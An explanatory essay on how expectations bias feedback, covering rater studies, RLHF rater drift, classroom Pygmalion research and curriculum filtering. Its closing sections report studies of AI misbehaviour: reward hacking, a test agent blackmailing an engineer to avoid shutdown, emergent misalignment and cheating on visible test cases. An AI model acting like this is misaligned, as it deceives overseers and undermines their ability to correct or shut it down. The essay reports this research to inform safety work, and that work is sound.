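High expectations can lower a score as well as raise it. In *An Attributional Analysis of Achievement Motivation*, Weiner and Kukla (1970) asked 20 male students at the University of California, Los Angeles, to imagine they were teachers giving pupils feedback on an exam. The students knew whether each pupil had ability, whether the pupil had tried, and which of five results the pupil had got, from excellent to clear failure. For each of the 20 combinations, they could give one to five gold stars as a reward, one to five red stars as a punishment, or no stars.

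The exam result had the largest effect. Among pupils with the same result, the students responded more favourably to those who had tried than to those who had not, and to those without ability than to those with it. They were most generous to a pupil who succeeded through effort despite low ability, and harshest on an able pupil who failed without trying. Weiner (1980), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, later compared the low-ability pupil who succeeded to a disabled person who finishes a marathon.

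Effort affected the stars more reliably than ability did. When 18 male high school students from a poorer area did the same task, they also rewarded effort, but ability made no difference. Among 47 women training to be teachers, ability mattered again, though less than effort. All the pupils were imaginary, and the stars were explicitly rewards or punishments, so the same people might have based marks on a real exam more on the result.

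In the label experiments, a flattering label tended to raise an AI judge's score, probably because the judge still had to decide how good the work was. Here the exam result already showed how well the pupil had done, so the pupil's ability could only change how much praise the result seemed to deserve.

### The same step from three dogs

MacGlashan and colleagues found a similar effect when the learner was a computer program. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. They told each person that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them by a roundabout route, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

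After every step, the trainer set a slider between punishments, such as scolding or a mild electric shock, and rewards, such as praise and treats. The researchers coded its position from −50 to 50, with 0 for doing nothing. Each dog made three scripted walks. It behaved as described in the first two, and every dog took the alright route in the third. The researchers compared the ratings for the first step of the third walk, which was the same step in all three groups.

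| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People with a bad dog tended to reward the step, and the others tended to punish it. In earlier studies, trainers gave less praise as a learner improved, but they might just have been getting tired. Tiredness can't easily explain this result, because all three groups had already trained their dogs for two walks.

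However, the experiment does not show that ratings fall steadily as expectations rise. The alright and good groups did not differ reliably, and the alright group gave the lower average rating. If people had only compared the step with the dog's usual behaviour, the alright group should have rated it at about 0. Perhaps they expected their dog to have improved after two rounds of feedback, but the experiment did not test this. It also did not separate the effect of hearing that a dog was bad from the effect of watching it misbehave.

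### How an algorithm can unlearn good behaviour

Suppose a learner can choose between three actions worth 0, 5 and 10 points, and a trainer scores each action by how much better it is than the learner's usual one. The middle action scores 5 − 0 = +5 for a learner that nearly always takes the worst action, and 5 − 10 = −5 for one that nearly always takes the best. Both scores are good guidance, since the middle action is an improvement for the first learner and a decline for the second. An algorithm that treats them as two measurements of one fixed reward will average them to 0 and lose that guidance.

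The learner can also unlearn the best action. Suppose the algorithm keeps an average score for each action and always chooses the action with the highest average. While the learner is still a beginner, it tries the middle action and gets +5, then tries the best one and gets +10. It repeats the best action twice more, but by now the trainer expects it and gives 0 both times. The best action's average falls to about 3.3, so the learner switches to the middle action, which still has an average of 5. If the trainer is still watching, they can correct this by giving the middle action −5, which lowers its average to 0.

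*TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) proposed an algorithm with this weakness. TAMER learns to predict how much reward a human trainer will give for each action, then chooses the action with the highest prediction. In Tetris, it learned to clear an average of more than 50 lines by its third game. But it assumes that an action deserves the same feedback however good the learner has become.

MacGlashan and colleagues designed an alternative, COACH, which treats the feedback as an advantage. It uses the ordinary policy-gradient update, with the trainer's feedback in place of the reward minus the baseline, because the trainer has already subtracted what they expected. Feedback of 0 leaves the policy unchanged instead of lowering an average. A trainer can therefore stop praising an action once the learner has mastered it, or praise a mediocre action at first and punish it later.

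The baseline proof shows that even a mistaken expectation does no harm on average if the trainer subtracts the same amount from every action in a given situation and the algorithm uses the feedback immediately. The dog experiment doesn't show whether people subtract the same amount, because it compared ratings of only one step.

### The robot that stopped staying still

MacGlashan and colleagues tried both algorithms on a small wheeled robot with a camera. One of the researchers trained it with a games controller, giving feedback of +1, +4 or −1. With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours in less than two minutes each. With TAMER, it learned only the three simple ones, such as following a pink ball, and failed at the two that the trainer built up from simpler parts. In one of these, the robot had to go back and forth between the ball and a cylinder, but it forgot some of what it had learned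 about the ball while it was learning about the cylinder. In the other, the trainer used the ball to lure the robot to the cylinder and then rewarded everything it had done on the way, but TAMER cannot apply a reward to such a long series of actions.

The researchers then set up a case to show why TAMER forgets. They wanted the robot to stay still whenever it saw the ball, and to move forward if it saw only the cylinder. The trainer taught it to stay by giving many rewards in quick succession, which added up to a large score, and then taught it to move forward for the cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once for this, it moved forward.

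Suppose, with invented numbers, that TAMER predicted a reward of 8 for staying and 5 for moving forward, and then received a single reward of 1 for staying. If it averages the new reward with the old prediction, its prediction for staying falls to 4.5, and moving forward now has the higher predicted reward. Under COACH, any positive feedback makes staying more likely.

This shows that the failure can happen, but not how often it would happen with ordinary users, because the trainer was a co-author who deliberately used the kinds of feedback that COACH is designed for. COACH also has a practical drawback. It needs a person to keep rating what the learner currently does, while TAMER can keep using its predictions after the person has left.

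### Ratings collected while a language model improves

A reward model trained on individual ratings resembles TAMER, because it learns to predict a score for each answer from feedback that people gave at different times. If their standards rise as the model improves, the reward model could make a similar mistake. (This is an inference from the robot work, which did not involve language models.)

Suppose a model's answers in January usually have a quality of 5, and a rater scores an answer of quality 6 as +1. By June its answers usually have a quality of 8, and the same rater scores an answer of quality 7 as −1. A reward model trained on both ratings would learn to score the January answer higher, and would push the model back towards its older work.

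Showing raters two answers side by side avoids this particular problem. The usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rater's scores for the two answers. If the rater subtracts a standard $c$ from both, the difference is $(r_A-c)-(r_B-c)=r_A-r_B$, so the standard disappears. The June answer beats the January one with a probability of 73 percent, whether $c$ is 5 or 8.

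A change that affects only one of the answers does not cancel out. If raters are tired of long answers and now take 2 points off them, and the June answer is long, it scores 5 against the other answer's 6 and wins 27 percent of the time. A label attached to one answer can have the same effect.

Comparisons also don't show whether either answer is good enough. Two bad answers with scores of 2 and 1 produce the same probabilities as two good ones with scores of 7 and 6. This doesn't matter when training only involves choosing between answers to the same question, but it can matter when the learner decides how long to continue. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that loses 1 point for every step until it reaches its goal. Adding 2 points to every step would reward it for never arriving. Comparisons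 between clips of equal length cannot distinguish these two ways of scoring, because both clips gain the same amount.

### Judging against the best possible choice

Most methods for learning from comparisons assume that people choose the clip in which the learner collects more reward. Knox and colleagues doubt this. They describe one car speeding towards a brick wall and another that escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first car has lost no points so far, but most people would probably prefer the second car's driving.

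They propose that people choose the clip with less regret, meaning the one whose decisions fall less far short of the best available. For a single action, regret is

$$\text{regret}(s,a) = V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the most reward the learner can expect from situation $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the most it can expect after taking action $a$ there. This measures a decision against the best possible one, not against what the learner usually does. For the middle of the three actions worth 0, 5 and 10, the possible scores are:

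| How the trainer judges the middle action | Learner usually takes the worst action | Learner usually takes the best action |
|---|---|---|
| By its own value | 5 | 5 |
| Against the learner's usual action | +5 | −5 |
| Against the best possible action | −5 | −5 |

A trainer who judges by regret is demanding but consistent. Neither regret nor a comparison with the dog's usual behaviour fully fits the dog experiment. If people judged by regret, they would give negative feedback for the roundabout route in all three groups, which doesn't match how they responded to the bad dogs. If they compared the route with the dog's usual behaviour, their feedback would be neutral for the alright dogs, but they punished it.

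To test their idea, Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 choices from 50 people, who compared clips of a delivery van moving around a grid. The regret model typically gave people's actual choices a probability of about 57 percent (average prediction error 0.57), compared with 54 percent for total reward (0.62) and 50 percent for guessing (0.69). Regret described the choices better than total reward did, but it left much of the variation unexplained.

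Mistakenly treating regret as reward is often harmless. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if an algorithm learns the regret scores perfectly, using them as rewards leaves the best policy unchanged, because the best action in each situation has a regret of 0 and the others lose points. But small errors can cause trouble in long tasks. For example, if the algorithm wrongly gives positive scores to a few steps that form a loop, a robot may repeat them forever to collect the points.

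The difference between regret and total reward matters less for chatbots. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that developers usually treat a whole answer as a single step, which removes most of that difference. It could matter more for AI agents that work through long tasks.

### Evidence that raters' standards drift

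The best evidence of drifting standards comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on models whose versions did not change. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had many votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5 to 23.3 percent overall.

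The choice between the two answers was much steadier. The table shows monthly changes for the same pairs of models from January to August 2024, when Arena collected most of the votes.

| Vote | Change per month (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Both are bad | +1.91 |
| One answer wins | −1.96 |
| Tie | +0.05 |
| Stronger model wins, among votes with a winner | 0.00 |

The stronger model's share fell in the first months after the study period began in May 2023, when there were few votes, so the comparison has not always been this stable. But the 2024 figures are what we would expect from the formula for side-by-side comparison if voters had raised their standards equally for both answers.

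New voters cannot fully explain the change, because votes from the same network address also became harsher, by 1.90 points a month. People who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote, which suggests that they had formed their standards elsewhere. Seeing a strong model in one comparison did not make a voter harsher in the next, so any adjustment seems to be slow.

Harder questions are a more serious alternative explanation. After the researchers adjusted for the language, difficulty and length of the questions, the rise was only slightly smaller, at 1.57 points a month. Among easy English questions, it was 1.30 points a month. But the records contain no text, so the researchers could not check whether people voted more harshly on the same question and answers. They also could not tell whether voters demanded more or noticed more mistakes.

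This moving standard differs from the one in the dog experiment. Arena's voters didn't know which models they were judging, so they couldn't compare a model with its own past. They probably compared it with what they had come to expect of AI in general. Better models elsewhere could then lower the ratings of a model that hadn't changed. They could also raise people's idea of the best possible answer, and then even the ratings of someone who judged by regret would drift.

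There is little direct evidence about the paid raters who label training data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists drift among the common sources of error in preference data and recommends calibration tasks and regular audits. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to check for changes in a rater during labelling, but treats such bias as a possibility to investigate. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some answers from raters do not reflect a stable preference. None of these sources establishes how much paid raters' standards change over months.

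Ratings of synthetic speech can depend on what else listeners have heard. Listeners often rate recordings one at a time on a fixed scale, and developers treat the average as an absolute score. But the ADAPT Centre's *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric* describes four experiments in which these scores shifted with the quality of the other systems in the test.

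### Asking for a fixed standard

One way to deal with a moving standard is to give raters fixed points to judge against. In *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024) showed people videos of a robot making tea. One group of 18 rated how much of the task was complete, from 0 (not started) to 100 (finished). Another 18 gave ordinary ratings from 0 to 100. The table shows the average ratings at the end of three of the videos.

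| What the robot did | Progress rating | Ordinary rating |
|---|---|---|
| Made the tea perfectly | 91.5 | 95.1 |
| Dropped the cup onto the table, but finished the task | 89.0 | 62.7 |
| Dropped the cup at the start and failed | 23.4 | 91.0 |

People who gave ordinary ratings rated the failed attempt almost as highly as the perfect one, apparently because they were judging the robot's latest movements. Progress ratings also varied less from person to person when the robot made mistakes, though two of the four differences could have been due to chance. In a separate test with simpler tasks, progress ratings took no longer to give than ordinary ones. But making tea has an obvious end point, unlike writing an essay or giving advice. The researchers also did not test whether progress ratings stay stable over months.

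Rewording the question may not be enough to change the standard people judge by. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked people to compare routes in a driving game. Asking which route had "better immediate outcomes" moved their choices slightly towards total reward, but asking which reflected "better decision-making" did not reliably move them towards regret. Teaching people to calculate either quantity worked better. When they then judged a different game, though, the training in regret had no reliable effect, perhaps because it had tired them out. Most of these groups had only nine or ten people, so the results suggest what might work but not how well.

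A developer can also measure the drift and correct for it. Suppose raters give 50 saved answers an average of 6.4 out of 10 in January. In June, the developer mixes the same answers in with new ones, without identifying them, and the raters give them an average of 5.8. The raters have become 0.6 points harsher, so a new answer that scores 7.0 in June would have scored about 7.6 in January. This assumes that they have become equally harsh on all kinds of answer, so it is worth measuring the drift separately for short and long answers, or for easy and hard questions.

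Chen and colleagues tested a similar correction on 18 models. For each model, they used votes on pairs without that model to estimate how much harsher voters had become, then subtracted this from the model's own results. The correction reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. They suggest that using saved questions and answers would be a stricter check than using unchanged models, which still answer new questions.

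### Using relative feedback as it is

The alternative is to let people judge against their expectations and use an algorithm that treats each piece of feedback as an advantage for the current policy, as COACH does, rather than as a permanent score. This is the natural choice when a person trains a robot or a program live, because the trainer does not have to keep a fixed scale in mind and can give feedback on whatever still needs work.

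Developers who collect labels over many months should avoid mixing raw ratings from different periods. They can ask raters to choose between answers side by side, and include saved answers so that they notice when standards change. Chen and colleagues also suggest asking which answer in each pair is better and whether each is acceptable. The first question gives a steadier training signal, and the second shows whether the better answer is good enough to use.

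A developer may not want to remove all of the drift. If raters have become harsher because they are tired or bored, the old standard is the better one. But if users now expect more from AI, correcting every rating to the standard of two years ago would train a model to meet expectations that users no longer have. In that case, the corrected score is useful for measuring whether the model has improved, and the uncorrected one for deciding whether it is good enough today.

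## When expectations change how the learner develops

A teacher's expectation is self-fulfilling if it changes what a pupil learns, whereas expectation bias changes only the pupil's mark. The Pygmalion experiment, published in 1968, is the most famous test of whether teachers' beliefs can affect learning in this way.

### The children who were supposed to bloom

Robert Rosenthal, a Harvard psychologist, and Lenore Jacobson, the principal of a California elementary school, began the experiment in 1964. They gave the children an ability test and told the teachers that it could identify pupils about to make a sudden leap in learning. That autumn, they gave each teacher the names of a few such "bloomers". They had picked these children, about a fifth of the total, at random.

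A year after the first test, the children took it again. The 65 bloomers had gained 12.2 IQ points on average, and the 255 other children 8.4. Almost all of the difference came from the first and second graders. In first grade the bloomers gained 27.4 points and the others 12.0, and in second grade the gains were 16.5 and 7.0. From third grade up, being on the list made little difference. Rubie-Davies and Hattie (2025), in *The powerful impact of teacher expectations*, put the overall effect at 0.35 standard deviations.

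Critics attacked the test because it suited young children badly. Lee Jussim's chapter *The Once Raging and Still Smoldering Pygmalion Controversy* draws on critiques by the psychologist Richard Snow, who found that the whole effect depended on bizarre outliers and on IQ scores outside the test's proper range. A six-year-old who misunderstands the instructions one year and follows them the next can seem to gain dozens of points. With only 65 bloomers, a few such children could produce the result.

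Jussim also points out that the two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Teachers' expectations have no effect on IQ if the critics are right, and a small effect if the defenders are right, with a correlation that is often zero and never consistently much above 0.2. Neither position supports the popular idea that a teacher's belief in a child transforms the child.

### Why the estimates run from 0.1 to 0.9

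Later research established that self-fulfilling expectations do occur in classrooms, but not how large their effects are. In 1984 Stephen Raudenbush pooled 18 experiments in which researchers had given teachers false information about pupils' ability and later measured the pupils' IQ. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations. The false information had a clear effect when teachers had known the pupils for two weeks or less, but almost none when they had known them for longer, presumably because those teachers trusted what they had seen for themselves.

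This fits the Pygmalion experiment, in which teachers got the names at the start of the year. It also limits what such experiments can show, because teachers trust beliefs they form themselves more than a researcher's list, and those beliefs could have larger effects.

Most of teachers' own beliefs about their pupils are partly right, which makes it hard to isolate the effects of the beliefs themselves. *Self-fulfilling prophecies in the classroom* (Gentrup, Lorenz and colleagues, 2020) reports that teachers' judgments and pupils' measured achievement share about 40 percent of their variation. Researchers have to remove the accurate part of a belief and test whether the rest predicts later results. In a 2005 review, Jussim and Kent Harber estimated the self-fulfilling effect as a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2.

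*Teacher Expectations Matter* (Papageorge, Gershenson and Kang, 2018) separates the two using a survey of American students who were in tenth grade in 2002. Two teachers of each student said how far they expected the student to go in education, and they often disagreed. If both knew roughly the same things about the student, their disagreement should be mostly error, so the researchers could test whether students with one unusually hopeful teacher were more likely to finish college.

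Among 6,060 students, a 10 percent higher expectation from a teacher raised the chance of completing a college degree by about 1.2 percent (an elasticity of about 0.12). About 45 percent of the sample completed one, so the rate would rise to roughly 45.5 percent. The estimate would be too high if one teacher sometimes knew something relevant that the other did not, such as how hard a student worked outside class.

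Rubie-Davies and Hattie report far larger numbers. They reviewed three research programmes, one of them Rubie-Davies's own, that compared types of teacher. Teachers who readily believed stereotypes differed from those who did not by 0.92 standard deviations in their effects on students. The difference was 0.85 between teachers who treated strong and weak students alike and those who treated them very differently, and 0.87 between teachers with high and low expectations of the whole class.

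| Source | Comparison | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenthal and Jacobson | Randomly named pupils and other pupils | IQ | 0.35σ |
| Raudenbush | The same, across 18 experiments | IQ | 0.11σ |
| Jussim and Harber | Pupils whose teachers expect more or less than the evidence justifies | Later achievement | Correlation of 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Papageorge and colleagues | Students whose two teachers disagree | College degree | Elasticity of 0.12 |
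| Rubie-Davies and Hattie | Pupils of contrasting types of teacher | Various student outcomes | 0.85σ to 0.92σ |

Unlike the first four estimates, which concern a belief about a particular pupil, the last concerns a whole way of teaching. Teachers with high expectations of their classes also explained ideas more carefully, asked everyone demanding questions and managed behaviour better. Their pupils would probably have learned more from this teaching even if the teachers had not revealed their expectations.

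Comparing extremes also makes a difference look larger. Suppose pupils score 0.2 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation increase in their teacher's expectations. A researcher who compares teachers whose expectations are two standard deviations above average with teachers two below will find a gap of 0.8, although the effect per standard deviation is still 0.2. So the small and large estimates can both be correct, but a school can't expect to gain 0.9 standard deviations by telling its teachers to raise their expectations.

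Experiments that try to raise teachers' expectations are a better guide to that. *Pygmalion's 50th anniversary* (Timmermans, Rubie-Davies and Rjosk, 2018) summarises a review of 19 such studies, which raised expectations by 0.38 standard deviations and pupils' achievement by 0.30. The studies varied greatly in rigour, and some also changed how teachers behaved, so the gain in achievement may partly come from better teaching.

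Averages can also hide a few badly affected children. Timmermans and colleagues describe a study of first graders that found no overall effect of expectations by gender. But in a subgroup whose teachers strongly misjudged them, the children's learning moved in the direction their teachers expected.

### From a teacher's belief to a pupil's results

Rosenthal proposed four ways a teacher's expectations could affect learning. A teacher who expects more of a pupil may be warmer, give harder material, call on the pupil more often, and give better feedback. Harris and Rosenthal's 1985 meta-analysis supported all four to some degree. Warmth and material had the strongest links to both expectations and results.

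The evidence that teachers' expectations affect achievement through feedback is weak, though this seems the most obvious way for them to do so. In the meta-analysis, expectations had an average correlation of 0.13 with feedback, and feedback had an average correlation of 0.07 with achievement. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate that a pupil whose teacher's expectations are one standard deviation higher would gain about 0.009 standard deviations in achievement through feedback, which is practically nothing. However, the averages combine different kinds of feedback, some of which seem to work in opposite directions.

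Gentrup and colleagues studied how teachers' expectations affect learning by following 1,026 first graders in 64 German classrooms and filming lessons in 19 of them. Children whose teachers expected too much of them at the start of the year did better in reading and mathematics by the end, after the researchers allowed for ability, motivation and earlier achievement. Children whose teachers expected too little did worse in reading only. Teachers gave the two groups different feedback, but this explained little of the difference in learning.

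Harder material is a more intuitive explanation, since a child can't learn fractions from a teacher who never teaches them. In Rubie-Davies's research, teachers with low expectations thought weak pupils needed repetitive tasks, while those with high expectations wanted everyone to have challenging ones. But the evidence for this explanation is also mixed. Gentrup and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which ability grouping, one way of giving pupils different material, explained only a little of the effect.

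Students' own beliefs may matter too. Papageorge and colleagues found that students whose tenth-grade teachers were more hopeful did more homework in twelfth grade, had better grades and expected to go further in education. It is unclear whether the students' higher expectations led to better grades or resulted from them.

Their study also gives a reason to doubt that teachers should aim only for accuracy. Teachers were too optimistic about most students, but white teachers overestimated black students less than they overestimated white students. Their predictions for black students were therefore more accurate, which put those students at a disadvantage because optimism helped.

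### What praise tells a pupil

When a teacher warmly praises a weak pupil for an easy success to encourage her, the praise can suggest that the teacher thinks she has little ability. In 1979 research by the German psychologist Wulf-Uwe Meyer and his colleagues, people read about two pupils who had done equally well on an easy task. The teacher praised one and gave the other a neutral response. Adults and older children tended to conclude that the teacher thought the praised pupil was less able, while younger children took the praise as a sign of high ability.

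Weiner and Kukla had found with their gold stars that people are most generous to those with little ability. The older participants worked backwards from this, taking generous praise for an easy task to mean that the teacher had expected this pupil to find it hard. Praise that might encourage a seven-year-old could therefore insult a teenager.

In 1998 Claudia Mueller and Carol Dweck published a famous set of experiments on praise. After fifth graders solved some puzzles, the experimenter told them all that they had done well, adding to some that they must be smart and to others that they must have worked hard. In the first experiment, 67 percent of the children praised for intelligence then chose tasks that would make them look good over tasks they could learn from, compared with 8 percent of those praised for effort. The experimenter then gave everyone a harder set and told them they had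 done badly. Afterward, the children praised for intelligence solved about one puzzle fewer than they had at the start, while those praised for effort solved about one more.

Yue Li and Timothy Bates (2019) tested 624 children in China and largely failed to reproduce the result on performance, finding little or no harm from praise for intelligence. Praising effort may still be sensible, but there is little reason to think that one sentence from an adult changes how well a child solves puzzles. Meyer's finding is more modest and more useful here, because it concerns only what a pupil infers. It shows that feedback can reveal an expectation the teacher did not mean to express.

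### Problems a model never gets to try

Like a teacher, an AI developer chooses the learner's material, often by estimating which problems the model can learn from. A teacher's warmth has no obvious counterpart in AI training, and a model that never sees its score can't infer an expectation from it.

In group-relative training, a model learns nothing from a problem when all the attempts in a group get the same score, so developers often use difficulty filtering to remove problems that look too easy or too hard. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) describes a filter based on two existing models, one weak and one strong, that each tried every problem 16 times. The filter dropped problems that the weak model solved at least 15 times. For science problems, it also required the strong model's success rate to be at least 50 percentage points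 higher than the weak model's.

That second rule was meant to remove ambiguous questions and questions with unreliable answer keys, but it can also remove good problems. If the strong model solves a problem 6 times in 16 and the weak one never does, the gap is 37.5 points, so the rule removes the problem. Any model the developer then trains will get no practice on it.

*Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps estimating problem difficulty during training instead. One version uses problems that the current model solves between 20 and 80 percent of the time. Because the estimates change as the model does, a problem that is too hard in the first week can qualify in the third.

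Either kind of filter can misjudge a problem by chance. If a model has a 5 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, a developer who discards anything it fails 16 times in a row will discard this problem 44 percent of the time (0.95 to the power of 16). With 64 attempts, that falls to about 4 percent. A 20 percent threshold is also unreliable with few attempts, since a problem with a true solve rate of 25 percent will fall below it in about 40 percent of 16-attempt trials.

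The mistake becomes self-fulfilling if nobody tries the problem again. The developer concludes that the model can't learn this kind of problem, trains it on other kinds, and finds at the end that it still can't solve this one. A filter that accurately measures what the model can do today can still exclude problems the model could learn to solve.

Some methods choose problems by learning progress, which is how fast the model is improving, rather than by its current success rate. Suppose a model has been solving half of its algebra problems for weeks, while its success rate in geometry has just risen from 10 to 20 percent. A filter that keeps success rates between 20 and 80 percent would include both topics, and one that selects for rates near 50 percent would favour algebra, but a method based on progress would give more time to geometry. Self-Evolving Curriculum (2025) estimates progress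 in each category of problem from the average size of the advantages.

A topic that the model never tries shows no progress, so these methods also have to sample every topic occasionally. A developer who uses a filter can likewise reserve, say, 5 percent of attempts for rejected problems. To test whether the filter limits what the model learns, the developer could train one copy with it and one without, then compare them on problems the filter would reject. Both copies should get the same total number of attempts, because the main argument for filtering is that it saves computation.

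This route works like the classroom effect, in that a belief about ability determines the material, and the material determines what the learner can learn. The learner doesn't need to know about the belief or care what anyone thinks. However, a developer usually bases the belief on repeated tests, while a teacher may base it on a pupil's accent. A model can also get better at a rejected problem by practising related ones.

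### What a model reads about AI

A pupil who keeps hearing that children like her are bad at mathematics may come to believe it. Language models learn from an enormous amount of text, and much of what people have written about AI describes machines that deceive or attack their makers. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), Alex Turner worried that a model which learns from this text that AI systems misbehave might misbehave itself. He told Transformer, in *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, that the idea was still "pretty hypothetical".

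Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic had already tried a small version of this. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, they trained models on invented documents about Claude, the company's AI model. One set described Claude as often cheating to get a high reward, and the other said it never did. Both sets discussed cheating but contained no examples of it for the model to copy. In the largest model, the rate of cheating rose from 4.7 to 9.1 percent after training on the first set and fell from 4.7 to 3.5 percent after training on the second.

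When the researchers gave the models training closer to an ordinary chatbot's, the worst behaviour disappeared and only small differences remained. But in a further experiment, they trained models in a setting that rewarded cheating. Earlier training had made all of these models look well behaved, yet those trained on text about a cheating Claude became markedly more inclined to seek reward than the others.

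In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test that covered a model's whole training. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text. One model got ordinary text, and another got text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two got ordinary text plus about 1 percent invented documents about AI systems facing high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

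The researchers then gave the models thousands of short scenarios, each with a good option and a tempting bad one. Some scenarios came from the same articles as the invented documents, and others came from textbooks that the documents had not covered. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option before any training as an assistant.

| Training text | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from textbooks |
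|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that good examples help is much stronger than the evidence that bad ones do harm. Documents about badly behaved AI made little difference to the first set of scenarios and none to the second. A model choosing at random would pick the bad option half the time, so 45 and 51 percent may come from models with no strong tendency. The filtered model did better than the ordinary one, which suggests that existing text about AI does some harm, but the filter removed so much text that it is hard to say which part mattered.

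All four models were then given the same training as assistants. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good examples chose the bad option 9 percent of the time, while the ordinary model chose it 34 percent of the time. The model trained on bad examples also did better than the ordinary one, the opposite of what we would expect from a simple self-fulfilling effect. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has had many examples of it.

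Adding the good examples only in the last 1 percent of the initial training worked almost as well as including them from the start. The rate after assistant training was 15.2 percent, compared with 13.2 percent for a model that had them throughout. The examples lowered average performance on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. The models were small, the researchers trained each version only once, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting in the world.

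*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested more capable models in more realistic scenes. In one scene, an AI agent learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and could blackmail him to prevent it. Training a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about admirable AI reduced its blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In a separate experiment, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

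They also found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a similar test when the AI in the scene had a name other than Claude. Their explanation is that safety training shapes the character called Claude, and that outside that character the model falls back on what it has learned to expect of AI in general.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose scenarios include misbehaving AI, has argued that all this matters less than it seems. It thinks that what developers reward late in training shapes a model far more than what the model read beforehand, and that this will become more true as reinforcement learning grows. Hu and colleagues' results support this view, while Tice and colleagues' results, published after the group made its case, weaken it. But Kutasov and colleagues also warn that their documents would not stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating.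 The group also rightly points out that if bad stories can make models worse, developers can write good ones, which is more practical than asking everyone else to stop writing about the danger.

The outcome resembles a self-fulfilling expectation in a classroom, but the mechanism is different. A discouraged student tries less or drops the subject. A language model has learned to predict text, and when it answers as an AI assistant, it produces what it has learned to expect from one. Its expectations can therefore affect its behaviour without any loss of confidence or effort. They also come from people who wrote about other machines, rather than from an evaluator who misjudged this model. The documents with the largest effects both predicted good behaviour and explained why an AI chose it, so part of their benefit may be ordinary teaching.

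### Asking for bad behaviour to prevent it

Nobody expects a pupil who is applauded for playing a bully in the school play to bully anyone afterwards, because she knows the applause was for following the script. In AI training, too, the instruction that comes with an act can change what the model learns from it.

Two papers from October 2025 call this inoculation prompting. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally a model learns both habits. When the researchers added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and removed it afterwards, the model answered new questions in English, but still often in capitals.

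They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so there is less pressure to change the model's general habits. A model with two parameters shows how this could work. One is a general tendency to speak Spanish, and the other is a response to the instruction, which adds to that tendency only when the instruction is present. Training to imitate a Spanish answer raises the general tendency by $1-p$, where $p$ is the chance that the model would have used Spanish anyway. With a learning rate of 1 and invented starting values, one training step has these effects:

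| Instruction during training | Chance of Spanish in training, before the step | Increase in general tendency | Chance of Spanish without the instruction, after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.99 | 2.6% |
| "You always speak in Spanish" | 95% | 0.05 | 1.1% |

Without the instruction, the model can fit the example only by becoming more inclined to speak Spanish in general. If the instruction is included, the model already predicts Spanish, so training hardly changes it. The model still has to learn to use capital letters, because the instruction doesn't mention them.

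The method matters for safety because models that learn to write insecure code without warning the user sometimes also start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues found that adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples almost eliminated emergent misalignment, although the models still wrote insecure code. An instruction of similar form that didn't mention any fault in the code did not have this effect.

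*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) used the method against the narrow habit itself. A small model was trained on programs that cheated by working only for the test case the model could see. When the training prompts asked for this kind of cheating, the model later cheated less and wrote correct programs more often. The instructions that worked best were usually those that had produced the most bad behaviour before training, as the arithmetic above would predict. But small changes in wording could matter a great deal. In an experiment on flattery, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" as if it was.

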